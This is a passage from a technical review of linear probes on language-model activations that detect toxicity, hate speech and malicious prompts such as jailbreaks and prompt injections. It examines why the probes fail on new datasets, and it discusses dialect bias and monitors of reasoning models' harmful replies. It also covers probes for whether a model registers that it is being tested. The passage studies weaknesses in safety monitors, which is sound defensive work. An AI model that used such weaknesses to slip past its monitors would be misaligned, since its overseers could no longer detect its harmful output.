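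Group names fall somewhere in between. A text counts as hate speech only if it attacks people for their identity, so replacing the name of an ethnic group with "my neighbours" can change the label. But a name alone never makes a text hate speech, because the label depends on how the name combines with the rest of the sentence. A classifier that adds up separate words has to give each name a fixed weight. A linear probe has an advantage because the language model has already combined the name with its context before the probe reads the activation. The training data still determine whether the probe uses that combination or just the name.

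Explicit abuse is also the kind that transfers best. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko note that it fits most definitions, including those of personal attacks and hate speech. Wiegand and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 85.8 on the Founta tweets, close to the 87.3 of a classifier trained on those tweets. They attribute this to the large share of explicit abuse in both datasets and to the datasets' less biased sampling. That explanation isn't settled, because Yin and Zubiaga cite other studies in which the datasets with the most abusive posts transferred best.

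A probe that detects swear words may be good enough for a site that wants to filter out profanity, even on texts from a new source. It would be close to useless for a site that allows swearing but bans sexism.

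## Register, prompt format and the token that is read

Register includes spelling, grammar and sentence length, and whether the writer is posting a tweet or giving a chatbot an instruction. It runs through the whole text, so researchers can't test its effect by deleting one word, as they can with a swear word or a group name. When a dataset's toxic texts come from one kind of source and its harmless texts from another, a probe may be able to separate them by register alone. Researchers can also introduce this sort of difference through the prompt they put around each text and the activation they choose to read.

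### Dialect

The best-documented example is African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied Founta and the Twitter dataset that distinguishes hate speech from offensive language. They used a word-based detector to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.35 with the raters' "abusive" label in Founta and 0.42 with their "offensive" label in the other dataset. If two properties each apply to half of the texts, a correlation of 0.42 means that 71% of the texts have both properties or neither.

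In the offensive-language dataset, dialect had a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech", at −0.06, so it would help little in training a probe to tell hate speech from everything else. But dialect becomes a useful cue if "hate speech" and "offensive" are merged into a single toxic class.

Sap and colleagues trained a small neural classifier on each dataset. In the offensive-language dataset, it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in Founta, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy hides this gap. On the offensive-language dataset, accuracy was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%), because raters had marked nearly all the AAE tweets as offensive. The error rates imply that at most 12% had any other label.

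The researchers then ran both classifiers on tweets from other collections, which had no toxicity labels. Both flagged AAE tweets more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect.

Some of the bias comes from the raters. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Workers given no extra information answered "yes" for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't establish which rate is right.

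Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Classifiers in use today still show it. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that toxic-bert, a popular open model, gives AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as Standard American English text.

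Swearing partly explains why classifiers label tweets in African American English (AAE) as hateful, abusive or offensive. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This reduced the share given those labels by roughly 20% to 30%, while the four aspects of AAE grammar they examined made little difference. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that heavy users of AAE expressions got substantially higher toxicity scores than other speakers, even when discussing nearly the same subject. Their data included spoken interviews as well as posts.

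Reclaimed slurs probably account for some of the remaining gap. On HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with ordinary profanity (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*).

To try to remove the bias during training, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier adversarially to ignore signs of AAE. They report substantially fewer false positives in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) call those gains small and argue for correcting the labels instead. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to non-toxic if a classifier judged the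 translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84%.

The table compares RoBERTa classifiers trained on the original Founta labels, on the third of the tweets that a model found hardest to learn, and on the corrected labels:

| Training data | Correlation of AAE with toxic label | False positives on AAE tweets | Flagging rate for Black authors relative to white authors |
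|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 0.35 | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Keeping only the hardest tweets weakened the correlation most but didn't reduce the gap between Black and white authors. Correcting the labels narrowed it, although it remained large. The false-positive rates are less informative because Zhou and colleagues measured them against the original test labels, and any classifier that flags fewer AAE tweets will tend to improve on that measure.

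A probe can use dialect only if the language model's activations encode it, and apparently they do. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a dialect direction in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Steering the activations along this direction made the models more likely to continue African American English text in the same dialect. The experiments don't involve toxicity, so they don't show how much weight a toxicity probe would give the direction.

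### Harmful requests in a familiar form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) directly examined the role of form in probes in *False Sense of Security*, published in the *Findings of ACL* in 2026. They trained probes to recognize malicious requests to a chatbot. Malicious intent is a different concept from toxicity, since someone can ask politely how to make a bomb.

The researchers' probes were support vector machines that read the last layer's activation at the last token. They were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the source datasets. The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. They tested these probes on three unfamiliar datasets: Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. When the harmful training requests came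 from ForbiddenQuestions, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.4% on the source data to 7.5% on HarmBench.

Here are some of the results, with the accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset converted to the share of requests that the probe flagged as malicious:

| Model | Harmful training data | Source accuracy | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
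| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the 7.5% is the share of them that scored above a fixed threshold. A misplaced threshold could produce such a figure even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, as in the two-feature model. Wang and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would show whether the probe still ranked them correctly.

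The Dolly results make it unlikely that the threshold is the main problem. If the scores of all unfamiliar texts had dropped by the same amount, leaving their ranking intact, the probe should still flag harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tested seven models with two training sets each. In 9 of these 14 cases, the probe flagged the harmful requests in HarmBench less often than the harmless ones in Dolly. The same was true of AdvBench in 5 cases.

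If the scores in each dataset are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC can also be estimated. For HarmBench against Dolly, the estimate is 0.54 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and 0.25 for the Llama-3.1-70B one. But for AdvBench against Dolly, it is 0.73 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, so moving that probe's threshold would help. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption, because without it flagging rates of 7.5% and 5.8% are compatible with any AUROC from 0.07 to 0.95.

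### What the probes may have learned

The probes may have learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that flagged questions as harmful would therefore classify most of HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly includes many ordinary questions and the ForbiddenQuestions probes flagged only 5% to 11% of it. Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect source accuracy for probes whose harmless training texts were factual questions. Perhaps the probes responded to a narrower form, such as asking how to do something. The paper includes no examples from the training datasets, so checking this would mean counting the forms of request in each dataset.

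To test the role of form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewritten requests. Accuracy was between 8% and 37% in all 24 combinations of model and datasets.

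The caption to these results misleadingly says that the probes keep high accuracy on the rewritten requests. A later passage in the paper makes clear that the correct label for these harmless requests was "benign", so an accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe still flagged 79.4% of them. If the correct label had been "malicious", the same accuracy would have meant that the probe flagged only 20.6%.

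The experiment is good evidence that form, or wording that survived the rewriting, was often enough to trigger a probe. It doesn't show that the harmful content had no effect, because a rewritten request could score well below the original and still be above the threshold. It would help to know how often the original scored higher than its rewrite. The probes may also have memorized some requests. The HarmBench accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which implies about 200 rewrites. The test split was 20% of at most 500 requests, or no more than 100, so some of the rewrites were probably of training texts.

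The researchers next had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their meaning but changing their form. The three models' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%:

| Model | Harmless rewrites of AdvBench | After paraphrasing | Harmless rewrites of HarmBench | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4% | 82.7% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
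| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

This supports the explanation based on form, but it doesn't show that the probes can recognize harmless content once the misleading form is gone. They may classify almost anything in an unfamiliar form as benign, as they did with most of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would have tested this. If the probes had classified those as benign too, the high accuracy in the table would reflect only the change of form.

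Wang and colleagues also tested whether probes respond to alarming words, using the safe prompts from XSTest, which look dangerous but aren't. One of their examples is "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. The prompts may also resemble harmful requests in form, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

The researchers' other argument about words is based on Naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out source texts, with most results above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording, so a probe's 99% accuracy isn't evidence that it detects anything deeper. But the probe may not rely on words itself, since two classifiers can agree on nearly every text for different reasons. A better test would be to check whether Naive Bayes also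 fails on HarmBench and AdvBench, and on the same requests as the probe.

The results don't depend much on the kind of probe. Logistic regression and a small neural network also had an accuracy of only about 23% to 30% on rewritten requests. Whether the language model has been trained to follow instructions doesn't seem to matter either. Wang and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as marginally better on AdvBench, but in their figures the base model did better in two of three pairs.

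When instructed to answer "Yes" if a prompt was malicious and "No" otherwise, the language models themselves correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes therefore failed for some reason other than the models being unable to recognize harmful requests. Still, asking a model to judge a request changes its input, and may cause it to compute something it wouldn't compute from the request alone.

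### The prompt around the text

Such additions can have a large effect. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that it is being tested. These are usually difference-in-means probes that contrast prompts announcing a test with prompts describing normal use. Noël wrote six descriptions of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, or wrappers. He placed the same tasks inside every wrapper, so that only the added text varied.

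Two separate halves of the tasks gave almost identical directions when the wrapper was the same (cosine similarity 0.9995). Directions from different wrappers had an average similarity of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording of the test announcement accounted for 39.9% of the variation in direction, and the wording of the normal-use description for 31.5%. The remaining share common to all wrappers was 27.3%.

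The tasks hardly mattered because they appear on both sides of the subtraction, so their contribution largely cancels, leaving the difference between the two descriptions. That difference includes everything that distinguishes them, not just whether they mention a test. One description of normal use was about an agent halfway through a job, and another was about a private chat, so some disagreement between the directions is unsurprising. Someone who tried only one wrapper would not see this disagreement, even with more tasks.

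The effect of a prompt format on a toxicity probe depends on which texts have it. If only the toxic training texts have a certain format, the format becomes part of the probe's direction. This could happen if the toxic texts came from chat logs and the harmless ones from a comment section. If both classes have the same format but the target dataset has a different one, the format largely cancels out of the direction. The change in format may still raise or lower every target score, which calls for a new threshold. It can also change how the model processes the text inside the format, and then a new threshold won't be enough.

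Small details of preparation can affect a probe's scores. Noël reconstructed a published method in 12 ways that were all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers he included, whether he dropped blank tokens and the marker at the start of the text, whether he cut long prompts, and how he encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the probes' scores, more than any other single factor. A change in line-break encoding once reversed the sign of one of his main results. His main comparison used only four language models from one family, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere. Still, a probe could fail on a new dataset because someone prepared the texts differently.

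### The choice of layer

People often select the layer with the best score on held-out source texts, which is a poor guide when several layers score about the same. Wang and colleagues compared three layers, using Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval as the source and AdvBench as the target:

| Model | First layer: source / AdvBench | Middle layer: source / AdvBench | Last layer: source / AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
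| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2% / 24.0% | 99.7% / 38.4% | 99.6% / 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9% / 23.3% | 99.6% / 31.7% | 99.5% / 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% / 32.5% | 99.9% / 46.0% | 99.6% / 43.4% |

Probes on the middle layer were the most accurate on the source dataset in all three models, by at most 0.3 percentage points. On AdvBench, they did 10 points worse than last-layer probes for Llama but slightly better for the other two models. No layer came close to solving the transfer problem.

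At the first layer, the model has had little opportunity to combine the words of a request, yet the last token's activation was enough to classify 94% to 98% of texts correctly. Some simple difference between the two datasets must therefore have separated the source classes. If one dataset consists mostly of questions and the other of commands, that difference could be the final punctuation mark.

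Noël found that the best layer was often poorly determined. When he resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in the worst case across 83%. Two researchers with different samples from the same source could therefore choose quite different layers and get different results on a target, even if neither made a mistake.

### Averages, last tokens and text length

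The choice between averaging the activations and reading only the last one matters most when the source and target texts differ in length. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single toxic word in a long text, as in the earlier fifty-token comment.

Suppose that a toxic word adds 21 to a token's score, that other tokens score −1 on average, and that each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. In a text of T tokens, one toxic word raises the average by 21/T, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 4/√T. With a threshold of zero, the results for texts of two lengths are:

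| Length | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 81% | 21% | 0.88 |
| 50 tokens | 15% | 4% | 0.70 |

The insult and the direction are the same in both rows. A probe trained on tweets could therefore fail on long forum posts both because its threshold is misplaced and because it ranks the posts less accurately. If hostility is spread evenly through a text, however, every token contributes, the noise averages out, and longer texts become easier to classify. Real tokens influence one another, so the actual numbers would differ.

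Reading only the last token avoids this dilution, but the activation depends on how the text ends. A comment may end with a full stop, a link or an emoji, and a RealToxicityPrompts prompt stops in the middle of a sentence. An insult at the start of a long post affects the score only if the model has carried that information to the last token. In a chat format, the last token may be a marker that opens the model's turn. That marker is the same for every text, and its activation may reflect the coming reply more than the message's tone.

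Reading the last token instead of the average doesn't remove the influence of the prompt. When Noël did this, directions from different wrappers had a similarity of 0.35, almost the same as with the average.

Length can also be a confound. Noël found that length alone separated harmful from harmless instructions in a widely used set with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe trained on such data could learn to associate length with harm, and then make systematic errors on a target dataset where the harmful texts are shorter. Comparing toxic and harmless texts of similar length in the target dataset would remove this cue from the test. Repeating the comparison for short and long texts would show whether the probe's ranking gets worse with length.

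## What happens when probes are moved between datasets

Researchers measured poor transfer in text classifiers before they looked for it in probes. Yin and Zubiaga's review describes a study of four datasets in which classifiers lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 when tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, and another study in which they lost more than 30. Training such a classifier changes the whole model, so its representation of text may become too specialized. Training a probe leaves the representation unchanged. If overspecialized representations were the main reason for the losses, probes should transfer much better than these classifiers.

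Probes trained on one dataset often don't work well on another. Most published measurements concern concepts close to toxicity, such as implicit hate speech and malicious prompts, and the probes and metrics differ from study to study.

### Implicit hate speech

Cheremetiev and colleagues tested transfer between the Implicit Hate Corpus, SBIC, DynaHate and ToxiGen. They used four embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a whole text into a single vector. The smallest, E5, has 560 million parameters, and the largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion. In one set of experiments they froze the embedding model and trained only a small classifier on its vectors, and in the other they fine-tuned both together.

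They call the frozen version "linear probing", but their classifier has two layers with a non-linear step between them. They also begin every input with an instruction to classify the text as hate or no hate, which may affect what the vectors contain.

They trained on either the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), without its explicit hate, or SBIC. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Trained on | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
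|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, frozen | IHC | 72.8 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| E5, fine-tuned | IHC | 79.6 | – | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | IHC | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | IHC | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| E5, frozen | SBIC | 52.6 | 80.9 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| E5, fine-tuned | SBIC | 58.7 | 86.7 | 63.8 | 75.1 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | SBIC | 63.6 | 85.6 | 66.6 | 77.0 |

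The missing value is probably a misprint. The paper gives a macro F1 of 72.6 and an accuracy of 67.9%, but with two classes macro F1 can't be higher than accuracy. The next model in the table has the same 72.6, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

Freezing NV-Embed lowered its score by only 1.4 points on the IHC, but by between 4 and 8 points on the other three datasets. But fine-tuning doesn't always help transfer. Fine-tuned E5 scored 7 points higher than frozen E5 on the IHC but 3.5 points lower on DynaHate.

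Two models can also have nearly the same source score and transfer very differently. A fine-tuned Llama3-8B and a frozen Jasper (an embedding model with 2 billion parameters) scored 78.4 and 78.3 on the IHC, but 63.4 and 74.9 on ToxiGen. Across the five runs, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on ToxiGen and half a point on the IHC, so repeated runs of the same training setup can score about the same on the source dataset and differ on the target.

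The choice of target dataset matters just as much. NV-Embed fine-tuned on the IHC scored 84.8 on ToxiGen, close to the 86.7 of a version fine-tuned on ToxiGen itself. On DynaHate it scored 72.6, compared with 90.4 for a version fine-tuned on DynaHate. The gap may be larger on DynaHate because its annotators were trying to fool a classifier, while ToxiGen's statements are mostly plain claims about minority groups. Prior exposure to the datasets could also have helped some models, though Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the datasets in the embedding models' published training details.

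The IHC and SBIC each served as both source and target, so the frozen results include classifiers trained on the target dataset for comparison. With NV-Embed's vectors, a classifier trained on the IHC scored 72.7 on SBIC, while one trained on SBIC scored 85.6. On the IHC, the classifier trained on SBIC scored 63.6 and the one trained on the IHC scored 79.8. The vectors therefore contain information about the target labels that the source classifiers did not use. Some of that information may concern the labelling rule, since SBIC's label covers offensive posts in general.

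### How much of the loss is the threshold?

The SBIC classifier with frozen NV-Embed vectors was 64.5% accurate on the IHC, while always answering "not hate" would be about 71% accurate. One likely reason is that 54% of the texts in SBIC are hateful, compared with 29% in this version of the IHC.

The accuracy and macro F1 imply that the classifier caught roughly 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. AUROC was not reported, but if the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, it was about 0.79 for this classifier and about 0.89 for the one trained on the IHC. Under the same assumption, the best threshold would raise the accuracy from 64.5% to about 76%, still well below the 83.8% of the target-trained classifier. The threshold therefore probably accounts for more than half of the lost accuracy, and poorer ranking for the rest.

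### Harmful replies from reasoning models

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tried to predict from a model's activations during reasoning whether its final reply would be harmful, using AUROC as the main metric. Harmfulness is broader than toxicity, since polite instructions for a crime are also harmful.

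Their probes are much more complex than linear probes. Each one reads 12 to 14 layers. At every layer, a small neural network transforms each token's activation, the probe keeps the highest value of each output so far, and a linear step turns these maxima into a score. The probe then combines the scores across layers. It has 46 to 86 million parameters, compared with 1,025 for a linear probe on GPT-2 medium. Replacing the small networks with linear ones lowered the AUROC on the source's own test set by only about 0.01 in three models. A simpler probe might have done almost as well there, but this comparison doesn't cover transfer.

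The researchers trained the probes on existing prompts and replies, placing each pair in a fixed template that describes the content as possibly harmful and using the dataset's own labels. At test time, they applied the probes to the prompt and the model's own reasoning instead. WildGuard, an automated safety classifier, labeled the model's reply as harmful or not. Even a test on the source dataset therefore changes both the format and the source of the labels.

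The experiments used four datasets. WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. Aegis is another safety dataset, BeaverTails consists of questions and answers in fourteen categories of harm, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained on WildGuardMix. The last two columns are for a second classifier that takes the probe's scores as input.

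| Model | WildGuardMix test set | Aegis | Aegis, second classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Aegis, second classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.928 | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.862 | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
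| Gemma-4-31B | 0.817 | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

All seven probes ranked replies less accurately, but the size of the drop varied widely. The five Llama and Qwen probes kept an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. For Gemma-4-12B, the harmful reply had the higher score in only 31% of pairs. The standard error is 0.045, so this is a clear reversal, not chance. Reversing the sign of the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC of 0.462 for Gemma-4-31B is within one standard error of 0.5, so that probe may have been unable to rank the replies usefully.

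Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that the probe mostly detects dangerous requests. If Gemma refuses the most obviously dangerous ones, its harmful replies will mainly follow milder requests, which get lower scores. Using the maximum score over all tokens could make this worse, because the probe's strong response to the prompt can still affect the result after the reasoning has turned towards a refusal. Comparing the probe's scores with separate labels for the prompts would test this explanation.

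### What the second classifier recovered

The second classifier uses the probe's scores instead of the activations. The researchers ran the probe after every token to get a sequence of scores for each text. They summarized each sequence in 55 numbers, including its average, final value and slope, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on these numbers.

With labelled examples from Aegis, the random forest reached 0.933 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.907 for Gemma-4-31B. The probe's scores must therefore have contained information about the Aegis labels, so a lack of that information in the activations can't explain the poor transfer for these models. These figures are more like a lower limit on what a new probe trained on Aegis activations could achieve.

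Most of the recovery didn't require labels from Aegis. A random forest trained on WildGuardMix alone scored 0.802 and 0.835 for the two Gemma models, closing about four fifths of the gap between the original scores and those of the forests trained on Aegis.

It is less clear that the rise and fall of the score made the difference, because the random forest was trained on the model's own reasoning, labelled by what the model went on to do, while the probe was trained only on texts in a template. On the WildGuardMix test set, training the probe on the model's own reasoning raised its AUROC from 0.862 to 0.963 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.817 to 0.934 for Gemma-4-31B, without a second classifier. Training on this reasoning might also explain much of the recovery on Aegis.

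The researchers also tested every combination of four training datasets, four test datasets and seven models. The probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations and at least 0.80 in 49. At least seven of those 49, the WildGuardMix results above, tested the probe on the dataset it was trained on. So at most 42 of the 84 transfers to a different dataset, or half, reached 0.80.

Transfer to ToxicChat was strong, but most of its harmless messages are everyday requests, which a probe can separate from attacks without tracking harm precisely. A high AUROC there would be stronger evidence that a probe detects harm if the harmless messages also looked dangerous.

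Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried replacing the maximum with attention, a learned weighting of the tokens. Of the four models they tried this on, Qwen3-14B had the best results on validation data from the source dataset. On Aegis, its AUROC fell from 0.725 to 0.471, while R1-Llama-8B's rose from 0.733 to 0.791. Choosing a model by its validation results would have led to the probe that transferred worst.

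### The leave-one-dataset-out test

Most people who build a probe for practical use would train it on several datasets. Testing every pair doesn't show how well such a probe would handle a new source of text. A leave-one-dataset-out test does. With K datasets, it works as follows:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
2. Train a probe on the other K − 1.
3. Test the probe on the dataset that was removed.
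4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixes all the texts, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Nearly every dataset then appears in both training and testing.

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model has to process, such as an email. A prompt injection can be civil, so a good detector of malicious prompts wouldn't necessarily detect toxicity.

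His main probes are linear. They use logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the user's message. He merged two similar datasets for the test, leaving 17, and pooled all the scores to calculate one AUROC:

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

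The four models score almost identically in cross-validation, but differ by up to 9 points on unfamiliar datasets. Llama scored 0.997 on the official held-out parts of six datasets, so testing on new texts from familiar datasets didn't reveal the problem either. Llama's figures are for its last layer, while Fomin chose the other models' layers by their accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those models' results in the right-hand column may be slightly optimistic.

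Accuracy on individual datasets varied far more than the pooled figures suggest. For the six datasets with official held-out parts, the Llama probes had these accuracies:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
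| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-playing) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (attempts to override instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts. Still, the drop in accuracy ranges from about 1 point to 25 points, and accuracy on held-out texts does little to predict it. Mosscap had the highest accuracy when the probe was trained on other Mosscap prompts, but its accuracy fell 20 points when the training data included none.

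Datasets that contain the same kind of attack can give very different results. The Llama probe flagged 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 43% of those in HarmBench when that one was left out. Many of Wang and colleagues' probes also failed on HarmBench. Results also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99% of the prompts and one on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none.

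### How strict is the test?

The difficulty of a leave-one-dataset-out test depends on what remains in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other. Similarly, keeping Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments in the training data would make a test on Civil Comments easier for a toxicity probe, because the two datasets have closely related definitions of toxicity. A stricter test would leave out all the Jigsaw datasets.

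More training data doesn't always help, however. Accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin left out the other two injection datasets as well.

An audit of the collection found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had an exact duplicate in another dataset. As with the Waseem posts in SBIC, this overlap makes the test easier, so transfer looks slightly better than it is.

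### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Together, these 11 datasets make up 61% of the texts. A probe can classify these texts correctly just by recognizing which dataset each one comes from.

Suppose each text were scored only by the share of malicious texts in its dataset. With the dataset sizes and shares that Fomin reports, this would classify 90% of texts correctly and have a pooled AUROC of 0.97, without using the content of any prompt. The 0.996 from cross-validation is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

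Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each ideally representing one recognizable property. With the ordinary last-layer activations that the main Llama probe takes as input, accuracy was 89.1%. Both figures are far above chance, although the malicious-prompt probe may not use all of the information that distinguishes the datasets.

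Single-class datasets don't necessarily make the gap between the two tests larger. Some ordinary instruction datasets remain easy even when left out of training. The Llama probe correctly passed 99.6% of the prompts in Dolly and 98.0% of those in OpenOrca. Datasets like these keep the average loss down.

Fomin therefore also calculated the gap for datasets that contain both classes, excluding BIPIA, an injection dataset that is 95% malicious. On the remaining five, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation. This is good evidence that single-class test sets don't explain the whole gap. But the training data still included single-class datasets, so the probes could have learned to associate one dataset's style with malice and another's with harmlessness. Repeating the experiment with only mixed datasets in training would show how much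 this affects the results.

The paper gives a gap of 41.1 points when BIPIA is included, which doesn't fit its other results. The probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA, so its accuracy there can't have fallen by more than 36.9 points. When the datasets are weighted by size, the overall gap could be at most about 21 points.

### Pooled scores

AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, because there are no pairs of malicious and harmless texts to compare. Pooling datasets allows malicious texts from one to be compared with harmless texts from another. But in a leave-one-dataset-out test, a different probe scores each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe perfectly ranks the dataset it scores.

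The scores in Fomin's experiment seem to be scaled differently across datasets. On a range from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.01 for two of the mixed datasets and 0.73 for another. Ranking was also poor within some datasets. AUROC within each of the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 reflects both problems and doesn't describe any single dataset well.

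Pooled AUROC can also exaggerate differences between methods. A small neural network trained on the same Llama activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, 7 points below the linear probe, but its average accuracy on the left-out datasets was 80.1%, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. The neural network may rank texts within each dataset almost as well but score them less consistently across datasets. Separate AUROCs for the datasets that contain both toxic and harmless texts would settle this. For datasets with only one class, a report can give the share of texts flagged, as long as it also gives the number of comparable harmless texts the probe flags.

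### Weights that depend on one dataset

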